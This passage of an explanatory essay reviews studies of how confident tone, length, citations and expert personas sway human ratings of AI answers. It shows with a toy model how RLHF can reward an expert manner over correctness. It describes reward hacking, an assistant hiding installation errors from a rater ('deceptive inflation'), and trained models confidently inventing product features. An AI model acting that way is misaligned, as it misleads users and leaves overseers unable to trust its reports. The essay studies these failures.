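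An explanation doesn't always make people more confident than other help does. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true, some with retrieved text and others with a model's explanation or both. Their average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when they were wrong. People who received only an explanation were less confident than those who received retrieved text, whether or not they were right. As with the nonsense statements, the time people spent was poor evidence of checking. It had almost no correlation with accuracy (r = 0.10), and among people who received a single explanation, those who took longer tended to be less accurate (r = −0.54).

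*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared four explanation conditions on two sets of decisions. The type of explanation had no clear effect on how well people's confidence matched their accuracy, but the set of decisions did, so a result from one kind of task may not carry over to another.

### How Chatbot Arena separates style from other qualities

Length also matters in the public votes that developers use to compare models. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The site uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn these votes into a single score for each AI model, then ranks the models by score. In 2024, LMSYS, the group that ran the site, began estimating how much of each score was due to style. Its *Does style matter?* (2024) explains the method.

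The regression adds four style differences to the usual formula. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of the two models, the probability that A's answer wins is

1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)).

Each z is the difference between the two answers in length, lists, headers or bold text, and each γ is the weight that voters seem to give that difference. The regression finds the scores and weights that best fit the votes. A model's adjusted score estimates how well it would do against another model that wrote in the same style.

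LMSYS divides each difference by the two answers' total, so that it depends on their relative size. For length, this is

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

Comparing a 40-token answer with a 20-token one gives 0.33, while comparing a 520-token answer with a 500-token one gives 0.02. LMSYS then rescales these values so the four weights are comparable.

In LMSYS's regression of votes between AI answers, length had a weight of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the features were scaled by standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of votes between equally strong models, and an answer one standard deviation ahead in lists would win about 51%. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because longer answers tend to contain more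 lists. The weight for any feature therefore depends on which others are in the regression.

The adjustment moved Grok-2-mini down from sixth to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from sixth to 11th, and moved Claude 3 Opus up from 16th to tenth. The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily correct because, as LMSYS points out, length may go with qualities that deserve votes. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, may make an answer both longer and better, and adjusting for length then takes away some of the credit the model has earned. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials, which could separate the effect of length from that of quality.

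The site later added emojis and emotional tone to its analysis. According to Arena's *Sentiment Control*, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. Arena defined neutral as calm, factual and objective, which is how many people would expect an expert to write, so voters on the site don't seem to favour an expert manner in general. But very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena suggests that this is because some users ask a chatbot to insult them. Voting for an answer in the tone they asked for isn't a bias.

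Other rankings make similar corrections. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes one that adjusts for length, formatting and even loading time, which is unrelated to an answer's content. Such preferences can also carry over into training. *From Lists to Emojis* describes preference models biased towards lists, links, bold text and emojis.

### Citations, relevant and irrelevant

A citation helps a rater check an answer only if the rater opens it; otherwise it is a surface cue. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied which of these roles matters more, using a version of Chatbot Arena for models that search the web. They collected 12,652 votes on 13 models in the spring of 2025 and used the same kind of regression. Users preferred longer answers (a weight of 0.334) and answers with more citations (0.209). If one unit is again one standard deviation, an answer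 one unit ahead in citations would win about 55% of votes against an equally strong model.

For about 800 conversations, a language model then read the cited pages and judged whether each one supported the claim it was cited for. Answers with more supporting citations won more votes (a weight of 0.29), and so did answers with more irrelevant citations (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that citations may influence users whether or not the sources support the text.

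That is a plausible reading, but the analysis is correlational, as the researchers acknowledge. Answers that make more claims tend to have more citations of both kinds, so people may partly have been voting for fuller answers. Some "irrelevant" citations were also near misses that a careful reader might forgive, such as a source on a related topic or a page that stated slightly less than the answer claimed.

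Users also seem to have cared which sources an answer cited. After accounting for the number of citations, answers that cited technology sites, community blogs or social media did slightly better, and answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse. Miroyan and colleagues found that Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or too old for news, though Wikipedia may be more reliable than a social media post on most topics. Users may have been judging how well a source suited their question rather than how authoritative it was.

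*SciArena* (2025) used a similar voting system, but its raters were researchers judging answers about scientific literature. They clearly preferred citations that supported the text. The link between votes and the number of citations was much weaker than in *Search Arena*, and length also mattered less, with a weight of 0.141.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of these comparisons from 102 researchers. They separated the number of citations from their diversity, which is low when an answer keeps citing the same few sources. They also accounted for length and for how much content each answer had that the other lacked. An answer was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win if it was one standard deviation ahead in citation diversity, but 3.5 points less likely to win if it was one standard deviation ahead in the number of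 citations. These raters seem to have liked a range of sources but not a large number of citations.

Hou and colleagues found the same two tendencies in a much smaller set of 169 comparisons, made by people who had doctorates or were working towards them. These raters also marked answers down when the citations in the text didn't match the reference list, a mistake readers can find without opening the sources.

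Language models that stand in for human raters favored diversity more strongly than the humans did. With the four models that Hou and colleagues tested, an answer one standard deviation higher in diversity was 5.2 to 7.5 points more likely to win, even though the models had no access to the sources. With one of these models, which was trained specifically to judge answers, long strings of citations also made an answer 12.8 points less likely to win.

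The researchers differed from the public in several ways: they knew more about the field, had access to the sources, and were judging scientific questions. The results don't show which of these differences made them less impressed by the number of citations. Measuring the effect of citations alone would require adding irrelevant ones to some copies of an answer without changing the rest of the text, and none of these studies did that.

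### Expert personas and AI labels

An assistant can also present itself as an expert or as a friend. For *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) wrote two versions of a conversation about coffee and heart health. The scientific version used statistics, technical terms and references to medical experts, and called filtered coffee "less atherogenic". The friendly version used jokes, emojis and informal language, and said filtered coffee was less likely to "mess up your cholesterol levels". Both gave the same information over three replies, one of which contained a factual error. Each reply linked to two pages with accurate information.

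The 57 participants each read one version, then answered three true-or-false questions, with a small bonus for each correct answer. The persona made no significant difference to how much they trusted the assistant, how often they agreed with it or how many questions they got right. Both versions scored well for trust. But with fewer than 30 people per version on average, the experiment would probably have missed a small or moderate effect.

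Degachi and colleagues report that people viewed the source pages less often with the scientific persona (p = .007). This would matter for raters because it suggests that a scientific manner discourages checking. But the evidence is weak. Two-thirds of the participants opened no links at all, while four viewed source pages more than 20 times each. The analysis used a Poisson regression, which assumes that the variance of the counts is about the same as their mean. Without predictors in the model, the variance was about 16 times the mean, so the p-value is probably much too low. The persona by itself also had no significant effect on how many different links people opened.

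The pattern also varied with *health literacy*, the ability to find, understand and use health information. People with low health literacy opened more links with the scientific persona than with the friendly one. They may have found the scientific persona harder to understand and wanted another explanation. Some participants complained that it was hard to follow. This fits the earlier finding that lay readers of popular science articles felt less need for expert advice. But the groups were small, and only 17 people across both versions had low health literacy.

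One participant said they were satisfied partly because the assistant had supplied links, which they hadn't checked. Others said they used a chatbot to avoid having to visit other pages. Such users may find citations reassuring without ever using them as evidence.

Degachi and colleagues describe other experiments with mixed results. Biro, Linder and Neyens (2023) found that people considered a health chatbot less usable when it presented itself as a nursing student than when it presented itself as a nurse or doctor. But Luce Lupetti and colleagues (2023) found that people were less likely to describe an agent as competent when it referred to healthcare professionals at a local hospital. Degachi and colleagues suggest that this made the agent seem subordinate to the professionals. Invoking experts can therefore backfire, although finding an agent usable or competent is not the same as believing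 a particular answer.

Knowing that an answer comes from an AI may raise or lower trust. Kabir and colleagues didn't tell their programmers which answers came from ChatGPT, but the programmers guessed correctly 81% of the time, using clues such as formal language, structure and length. So distrust of ChatGPT may have contributed to their preference for human answers, though correctness was the reason they gave most often. One participant in the coffee experiment said you should never trust an AI completely. In contrast, Hosking and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Robinette and colleagues in which people trusted robots in emergency evacuations despite evidence that they shouldn't.

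None of these studies gave people the same advice with an AI label and with a human label, so none could isolate the label's effect. The label matters most when people compare a model's answer with a person's.

### Which cues have causal evidence?

The best causal evidence shows that people are more likely to believe an AI answer when it states confidence or gives a longer explanation. Experiments also support an effect of assertive tone, although the assertive answers differed in content too. Wu and Aji experimented with deliberately flawed answers and found that bad grammar or brevity can lower an answer's rating more than a factual error.

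The experiments on complex wording and the scientific persona found no clear effect on how often people noticed errors or how much they trusted the answer, though the persona experiment was too small to rule out an effect. The evidence on formatting, emojis, cheerfulness and the number of citations is only correlational.

Raters can reasonably prefer clear prose. If two answers are equally correct, the clearer one is more useful and any mistakes in it are easier to find, so developers have good reason to train models to write clearly. The preference does harm when it leads a rater to choose a wrong answer over a right one, or to accept a claim they would otherwise have questioned. The public votes can't be used to measure how often this happens, because they record only which answer people liked.

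## Does an expert persona make a model more accurate?

Training a model to sound like an expert would do little harm if expert-sounding answers were also more likely to be right. Researchers can partly test whether they are by asking a model the same questions with and without an instruction such as "You are a physicist", then marking both sets of answers against a key. Only the instruction changes, so a consistent difference in accuracy must come from it.

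### Questions with known answers

*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) reports an early large test of personas. It used 162 roles, from lawyer and ecologist to mother and friend, and 2,410 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering school, university and professional subjects. Across four families of open models, no role significantly improved accuracy compared with using no role, and some roles reduced it. Roles from the same field as the question did only about 0.4 percentage points better than roles from other fields.

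Accuracy rose considerably when Zheng and colleagues picked the best role for each question after seeing the results. But a model that gets 162 attempts at a multiple-choice question will sometimes find the right option by luck. When they tried to predict the best role in advance, most of their methods did little better than picking one at random.

Later results are more mixed. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models on 27 sets of questions about facts, reasoning and mathematics. Expert personas usually helped or made no significant difference. With a fairly specialised persona, such as an expert in ancient history, Llama-3.1-70B did better on 37% of the sets and significantly worse on none. But with a very narrow persona, such as an expert in Minoan civilisation, Gemma-2-27B did worse on 22% of the sets and better on 11%.

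Luz de Araujo and colleagues also gave the models irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, which lowered accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case. A change in accuracy after adding an expert persona is therefore weak evidence that the model responded to the expertise.

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) found a clearer loss. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with a short expert persona and to 66.3% with a long one. In one example, a small model correctly gave the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice as 35/36. With a mathematics persona, it added 3 and 6 and concluded that nine outcomes gave a total below 3, when only one does.

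Hu and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, which is that a persona pushes a model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts. They also tested two models trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek's R1. Almost any persona, whatever its profession, improved these models' scores on reasoning, coding and science, so the extra text may have helped more than the expertise.

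### A reported gain of 44 points

Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim in favour of personas, in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They tested 20 models on seven sets of questions and report gains of up to 44 percentage points. Their persona prompts beat both prompts without a persona in about two-thirds of cases.

That count isn't good evidence of a benefit, because Khan and colleagues report only the best persona prompt for each model and question set. For 15 of the 20 models, they tried six persona prompts (two roles in three positions) and two ordinary ones. If all eight were equally good, a persona prompt would score highest by chance 75% of the time (6/8).

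The 44-point gain may also reflect answer format more than ability. Gemma3-12B scored 23% without a persona and 67% with one on five-option algebra problems, where guessing would score 20%. Yet it solved about 85% of a set of school word problems without a persona. Khan and colleagues used a program to extract the chosen letter from each response, so the persona may have made the answers easier for the program to find.

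Other scores in the study support the same conclusion. On a set of common-sense questions, adding only "Let's think step by step" cut Gemma3-12B's score from 85% to 33%. Another model, playing a poet, scored 4% on the algebra problems, far below what guessing would score, which suggests that the program often found no valid answer. Some of the smaller gains may be real, but Khan and colleagues ran no paired significance tests.

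### When an emergency doctor's persona helps

A persona can improve accuracy by changing how cautious a model is. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) had five medical models decide whether patients should stay at home, seek routine care or go to an emergency department. The cases included 1,466 emergency patients with a suspected stroke or mini-stroke and 201 people with less urgent complaints. Telling the models they were emergency doctors or nurses raised accuracy by up to about 20 points on the emergency cases but lowered it by about 10 points on the less urgent ones.

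The medical personas also made the models recommend emergency care more often. This would improve accuracy wherever most patients need such care, even if the models became no better at identifying which patients need it. The change may still be useful in a stroke unit, where missing a stroke is much worse than an unnecessary visit, but it isn't evidence that the personas gave the models more medical knowledge.

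### Depth, clarity and following instructions

Personas have a more consistent effect on how answers read. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open questions and another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, score the answers out of five. The table's last column shows the results when a search system and a third model chose a persona to suit each question.

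| Quality scored | No persona | General expert | Persona chosen for the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of expertise | 3.638 | 3.823 | 3.923 |
| Clarity | 4.896 | 4.716 | 4.550 |
| Accuracy | 4.054 | 4.052 | 4.005 |

The personas made answers seem deeper but less clear, and accuracy hardly changed. Overall, chosen personas did slightly better than no persona on requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain, but worse on requests for an explanation, such as how raising interest rates reduces inflation. The accuracy scores are weaker evidence than grading against an answer key, because a model judge may give higher scores to answers that sound expert.

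Hu and colleagues give a possible example of this. Their personas raised a model judge's scores for science answers by 0.60 points out of ten. The researchers attribute the increase to a structured format that suited the judge, not to new knowledge.

Newer models show a similar pattern. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on real requests in which users had given a model a role, and on the same requests with the role removed. Personas increased the judged depth of expertise in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, where it barely changed. But in all eight models, the share of answers that met every explicit requirement, such as a word limit or a ban on commas, fell by 17 to 30 points. A program checked the requirements, so this result doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

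It is unclear whether the personas made the content more correct. The main judge rated the persona answers more correct for seven of the eight models, but the direction of the effect changed when models from other companies did the judging. For most models, persona answers also contained slightly more unsupported details, such as statistics or references that looked invented. This difference disappeared once Ji and colleagues accounted for length, so the personas seem to have added these details mainly by making the models write more.

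### Is an assured answer more likely to be right?

The persona experiments measure the effect of asking a model to answer in a particular manner. They don't show whether a model's more confident answers are right more often than its hesitant ones, which could be true even if asking it to sound confident doesn't improve its accuracy.

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in *Wrong with Confidence*. They varied who the user claimed to be and never gave the model an expert role, but they also recorded whether five open models hedged, with phrases such as "I think", when answering 142 factual questions. They asked each question in full and again with a key detail missing.

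Assurance was a valid but very weak sign that these models were right. Among the answers they attempted, 88.9% of the right ones and 75.3% of the wrong ones contained no hedge, so the likelihood ratio for an unhedged answer is 0.889/0.753, or about 1.18. If a rater starts out thinking that an answer has a 50% chance of being right, the lack of a hedge should raise this only to 54%. A hedge is more informative and should lower it to about 31%, but most wrong answers didn't have one.

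### Models that copied ChatGPT's style

An older experiment shows how much a model's manner can improve without its knowledge improving. In 2023, several groups were training small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some reported that these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained their own imitation models and compared crowdworkers' ratings of them with their scores on tests of knowledge and skill.

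Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best imitation's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The imitations had become much better at staying on task, and had also picked up ChatGPT's lists, summaries and tone. The share of answers that GPT-4 rated as authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, an imitation explained the difference between two machine-learning methods in ChatGPT's tidy format, but the explanation was completely wrong.

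The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. ChatGPT scored 31. "Broad imitation" means training on a wide range of ChatGPT conversations. "Targeted imitation" means training on about 6,000 short factual questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of the test.

| Original model | No imitation | Broad imitation | Targeted imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
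| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Broad imitation lowered both scores and didn't improve results on MMLU or a coding test. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the models had learned ChatGPT's style but not its content, and that crowdworkers without expertise or much time could miss the errors. Targeted imitation did raise scores, so training on another model's answers can improve performance on a narrow task. Format may explain part of both changes, though, because the test rewards short answers that match the key exactly. Conversational training could make a model worse at giving such answers, and targeted training could make it better.

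### Changing a model's manner through training

Training a persona into a model changes the model itself, unlike prompting, so it could affect accuracy in ways that prompting doesn't. The closest evidence concerns a warm manner, not an expert one. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models on replies rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the same content. Across four tests of factual and medical reliability, the rate of wrong answers rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. Scores on MMLU and a mathematics test mostly held steady, so those tests alone would not have revealed the problem.

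Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether the warmth was responsible by training two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Errors rose by at most 3 points and in some conditions fell by as much as 13. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) questioned whether warmth was to blame in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained models on a larger set of similar conversations without changing the tone, and reliability still fell. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B lost 14 points on a mathematics test, whereas the version trained on warm replies scored slightly higher than the original model.

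Shi and colleagues show that training on the conversations can harm a model, whatever their tone. That doesn't explain why cold training did so little harm in the earlier study, which also used the same conversations for both styles. The effect of tone may depend on the model and the amount of data, which differed between the two studies.

A model's manner is therefore partly independent of its competence. The imitation study shows that training can make a model sound far more authoritative without giving it more knowledge. But a change meant to affect only its manner may also affect its accuracy, so the developer has to test accuracy again.

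The prompting experiments can't show what happens when developers train a model on people's ratings. Such training could reward correct answers and an expert manner at the same time, and so improve both. Many of the experiments also used multiple-choice questions, which leave little room for an expert manner. And a model with no persona may already sound like an expert, because developers usually train models on human preferences. In that case, the experiments compare an expert manner with a slightly stronger one.

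## When does a rating reward the expert manner over the right answer?

Training an AI on people's ratings could strengthen its expert manner while making its answers either more or less correct. A toy model with invented percentages illustrates when each would happen.

### Four kinds of answer

Suppose an answer is either correct (x = 1) or wrong (x = 0), and either sounds expert (s = 1) or sounds plain (s = 0). A rater can check a share v of answers, and gives those a 1 if they are correct and a 0 if they are wrong. The rater judges the rest by manner, giving a 1 to answers that sound expert and a 0 to plain ones. The expected rating is

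R = vx + (1 − v)s.

If the rater can check 30% of answers (v = 0.3), the four kinds of answer get these ratings:

| Answer | Expected rating |
|---|---|
| Correct and expert-sounding | 1.0 |
| Wrong and expert-sounding | 0.7 |
| Correct and plain | 0.3 |
| Wrong and plain | 0 |

A wrong answer that sounds expert is easily rated higher than a correct one in plain language, as might happen with the two explanations of the aeroplane wing. But a correct answer that sounds expert is rated higher than both, so a language model could get perfect ratings by giving answers of that kind.

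### How ratings change a model's answers

Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the starting model. Its main purpose, according to Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, is to limit the damage from errors in the reward model. If p₀ is the probability that the starting model gives a particular answer and p is the trained model's probability, training tries to maximise

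average of R − b × average of log(p / p₀),

with both averages taken over the trained model's answers. The second average, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the model hasn't changed. The number b sets the strength of the penalty.

To find the best probabilities, imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from answer A to answer B. For each unit moved, the average rating changes by R(B) − R(A), and the penalty changes by b × [log(p(B)/p₀(B)) − log(p(A)/p₀(A))]. If the gain were larger than the cost, the move would be worth making, and if it were smaller, the reverse move would be. At the best setting they are equal for every pair of answers, so

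p(B)/p(A) = [p₀(B)/p₀(A)] × e^((R(B) − R(A))/b).

Each answer's new probability is therefore proportional to its old one times e^(R/b). *EXACT* (2026) derives the same formula with calculus. A lead of 0.4 in the ratings multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by about 7 when b = 0.2 and by about 55 when b = 0.1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that as b approaches zero, the model gives only the top-rated answers among those the starting model could already produce.

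Real training only approximates this formula, and developers may repeat training, starting each round from the latest model. In theory, k rounds have the same effect as one round with the penalty divided by k, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). In its experiments, the reward model's scores followed that prediction, but true quality was higher after repeated rounds than after one round with a weaker penalty. True quality can therefore depend on how training is done as well as on b.

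### The same ratings from three starting points

The table shows what the formula predicts for three models that start with different mixtures of answers. The raters check 30% of answers in every case.

| Starting answers | Correct before training | Correct with b = 0.5 | Correct with b = 0.2 | Correct with b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manner unrelated to correctness | 50% | 65% | 82% | 95% |
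| Right answers mostly plain | 50% | 41% | 41% | 72% |
| Right answers always plain | 60% | 66% | 57% | 18% |

**When manner is unrelated to correctness**, each of the four kinds makes up 25% of the starting answers. Training improves accuracy because a correct answer is always rated 0.3 higher than a wrong one in the same manner. But with b = 0.2, the share of answers that sound expert also rises, from 50% to 97%. If the rating is the probability that a rater accepts an answer, the false positive rate (the share of wrong answers that raters accept) rises from 35% to 68%.

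This model's right answers are mostly plain. At the start, 45% of its answers are correct and plain, 5% are correct and expert-sounding, 10% are wrong and plain, and 40% are wrong and expert-sounding. With b = 0.2, correctness falls from 50% to 41%, while the mean rating rises from 0.47 to 0.76. A developer who looked only at ratings would think the model had improved.

With b = 0.1, correctness rises to 72%. Among expert-sounding answers, wrong ones start out eight times as common as right ones. The higher rating for being right multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 4.5 when b = 0.2, which still leaves wrong answers more common, but by about 20 when b = 0.1. Harder training helps here because the model can find answers that are both right and expert-sounding.

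**Right answers are always plain.** This model starts with 60% correct and plain answers, 35% wrong and plain, and 5% wrong and expert-sounding. None are both correct and expert-sounding, so the highest-rated answers, at 0.7, are wrong. Light training improves accuracy because most wrong answers are plain and get a rating of zero. Harder training then makes the few wrong, expert-sounding answers dominate its output. A developer who tested the model after light training would see an improvement and might reasonably decide to train it harder.

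### When the manner wins

Training on ratings is most likely to make a model less accurate when raters rarely check its answers, right answers tend to look less expert than wrong ones, and the model struggles to produce answers that are both right and expert-looking.

The effect of light training depends on whether right answers start out with higher average ratings than wrong ones. In this model, the difference between the two averages is

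v + (1 − v) × (share of right answers that sound expert − share of wrong answers that do).

When right answers are mostly plain, the difference is 0.3 + 0.7 × (0.1 − 0.8) = −0.19, so light training makes the model less accurate. Raters would have to check more than 41% of answers to make the difference positive. Under heavier training, a smaller increase in checking may be enough. With b = 0.2, checking 40% of answers instead of 30% would raise correctness to 57%.

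In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved a general version of this rule for any trait and tested it on agreement with users' mistakes. For each question that contained a mistaken belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the model wrote more answers, the one they kept agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreeing answers had the higher average, and less often on the others. The average scores therefore predicted the direction of change, although agreeing with a user is a different trait from sounding expert.

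A developer can make the same comparison before training by grading a sample of the starting model's answers against a reliable key, then comparing the ratings of the right and wrong ones. It is unclear how often right answers look less expert. In Sadi and colleagues' study, right answers contained fewer hedges than wrong ones, so favouring unhedged answers wouldn't have reduced accuracy under light training. In Hosking and colleagues' study, assertive answers had more errors, though perhaps only by chance. The risk is probably highest where a popular misconception comes with a neat technical explanation, or where the honest answer is that nobody knows.

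A model may combine accuracy with an expert manner on easy prompts. But training works on the answers to each prompt separately, and when a prompt is beyond the model's ability, all its answers are wrong, so training can change only how they sound.

Kwa and colleagues treat the reward as true quality plus an error. They prove that if the error is independent of quality and very large errors are rare enough, weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit. If extreme errors are more common, a model can earn very high rewards without improving. The two reward models they tested didn't seem to produce such extreme scores, but the researchers say independence seems to fail in practice. The small model's ratings stay between 0 and 1, so it can't produce extreme errors, but correctness can still fall when the expert manner isn't independent of correctness.

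Researchers call some of these failures *reward hacking*. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines it as occurring when a measure that tracks true quality for the starting model stops doing so under training. The model whose right answers are always plain fits this definition, but the one whose right answers are mostly plain doesn't, because its ratings favoured wrong answers from the start. A stricter standard requires that a higher reward can never come with lower true quality. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows that almost no imperfect measure can meet it, so we learn little about how likely ratings are to mislead training by proving that they could.

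### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters in the small model see the whole answer but can't always judge it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study raters who don't see everything that happened, such as someone who rates a chatbot's answer without seeing the web pages it read. In their theory, the rater forms a belief about what probably happened and rates the answer on that basis. RLHF then favours whatever looks best to the rater. Lang and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong, each relative to some reference model:

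- **Deceptive inflation:** raters overestimate the trained model by more than they overestimate the reference model, and it looks better to them.
- **Overjustification:** raters underestimate the trained model by less, but its true performance is worse.

Deceptive inflation doesn't require any intention to deceive. In one example, an AI assistant has installed graphics drivers and now has to install a package called CUDA. It can hide any error messages. A failed installation costs 5 points, and hiding the failure costs another r points. A rater who finds nothing about CUDA in the log thinks there is a probability q that the assistant hid a failure, and otherwise assumes that it never tried. The silence therefore looks like an expected loss of q(5 + r), compared with 5 for a visible failure, and hiding the error looks better whenever

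q < 5/(5 + r).

If r = 1, this is true for any q below 83%, so even a rater who thinks there is an 80% chance that an empty log hides a failure would prefer it to an error message.

In an example of overjustification, the assistant can install a package with a short log that mentions only errors, or with a long log that the rater would prefer not to read. Training favours the long log if the rater doubts that a log without errors means success, and favours skipping the installation if the rater is too trusting. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

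They prove that when RLHF prefers some other behaviour to the truly best one, the preferred behaviour must show at least one of the two failures relative to the best. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. Their experimental results closely matched the thresholds they had calculated, but the experiments were tiny simulations with artificial raters.

In the small model, a wrong expert-sounding answer is rated 0.7 too high, and a correct plain one 0.7 too low. When right answers start out mostly plain and b = 0.2, training raises the average overestimate from 0.28 to 0.41 and lowers the average underestimate from 0.32 to 0.06. Ratings rise and correctness falls, so the trained model shows both deceptive inflation and overjustification relative to the starting model. With b = 0.1, it shows neither, because the average overestimate falls to 0.20 and correctness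 rises.

Overjustification also shows that an expert manner can have a drawback, which the small model leaves out. Xiao and colleagues found that expert personas made answers seem deeper but less clear. If a correct answer has to sound technical to get a good rating, training may make it harder to read without making it more correct.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) extends the theory to raters who see everything but lack the competence to judge it, such as someone reading a mathematical proof they can't follow. Lang and Forré propose that developers work out what the rater believed and interpret the rating accordingly. In an early experiment they cite, raters watching a video sometimes thought a robot hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew this could conclude that the raters wanted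 the robot to grasp the ball, and reward actual grasping instead. Likewise, if raters chose the specialist-sounding answer about the wing because they thought it was correct, their choice is evidence that they value correctness, not jargon.

This would require a good account of what raters believe, and the proposal is still theoretical. Even a perfect account may not be enough, because Lang and colleagues show that people with different aims can sometimes give identical feedback. In four small tests, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour. A version that modelled the rater's beliefs found it three times, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck.

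Developers can also give raters more information. In *RLHS* (2025), evaluators saw simulated consequences of an AI's advice before they rated it. Models trained on these ratings were more useful than models trained on immediate reactions, and users remained highly satisfied.

### Does RLHF produce polite liars?

DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar* that RLHF systematically trains models to speak as if they know things they don't. On this account, raters prefer helpful, thorough and polished answers and mark down those that refuse or admit uncertainty, so training favours confident wording even when the confidence isn't justified. DeVilling likens the result to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is speech that is indifferent to the truth. Frankfurt distinguished this from lying because a liar has to care about the truth in order to hide it.

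DeVilling also distinguishes a model's calibration from how it words its answers. If a model is 70% confident in each of 50 answers and gets 35 right, its internal confidence is perfectly calibrated. But if it states every answer as plain fact, readers can't tell from the wording that 15 are likely to be wrong.

Truth has some influence on the reward in practice, because raters check some answers and developers also reward correctness in other ways. When raters never check anything (v = 0), accuracy in the small model stays at 50% if manner starts out unrelated to correctness, although with b = 0.2 about 99% of answers end up sounding expert. If right answers start out mostly plain, accuracy falls to 12%. Indifference to truth therefore reduces accuracy only when wrong answers already sound more expert than right ones.

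*The Polite Liar* offers little evidence of its own. DeVilling describes it as a conceptual paper with illustrative examples. In one, an unnamed commercial model gave the exact time in Tokyo without access to a clock, then apologised when challenged. The example shows that a trained model can make things up confidently, but not that RLHF was the cause, because there is no comparison with the same model before RLHF. DeVilling also cites a study in which evaluators preferred a chatbot's medical answers to doctors' answers. Nobody had separately assessed the accuracy of the answers, so the preferred ones may also have been more accurate.

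DeVilling cites *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) for the key claim that raters prefer assertive answers to hedged ones. Raters in that study chose the best summary of a Reddit post. They could compare each summary with the post, so the task is a poor guide to how people rate answers they can't check.

Other studies support the claim better. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, raters flagged the fewest errors in assertive answers. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that every reward model it tested favoured answers with high stated confidence. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that the problem persists in newer reward models. All five it tested, including one at the top of a leading benchmark, scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the right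 answer contained the hedge, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. But reward models don't favour everything that might make an answer sound expert. Several of the newer ones also scored long answers lower, apparently because their developers had overcorrected an earlier preference for length.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that RLHF can cause such behaviour. It compared small models before and after training for user satisfaction. In a simulated shop, when one model had no information about whether a product had the feature a customer wanted, it said the product had it 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% afterwards. But vague phrases such as "studies suggest" also became more common, which fits DeVilling's claim about indifference to truth better than the claim that training always makes models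 sound more certain.

DeVilling proposes rewarding answers whose confidence is proportional to the evidence, but concedes that measuring the strength of that evidence is still unsolved. Non-expert raters face the same difficulty, because they can notice a hedge without knowing whether the evidence justifies it.

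## What happens to models trained on such ratings?

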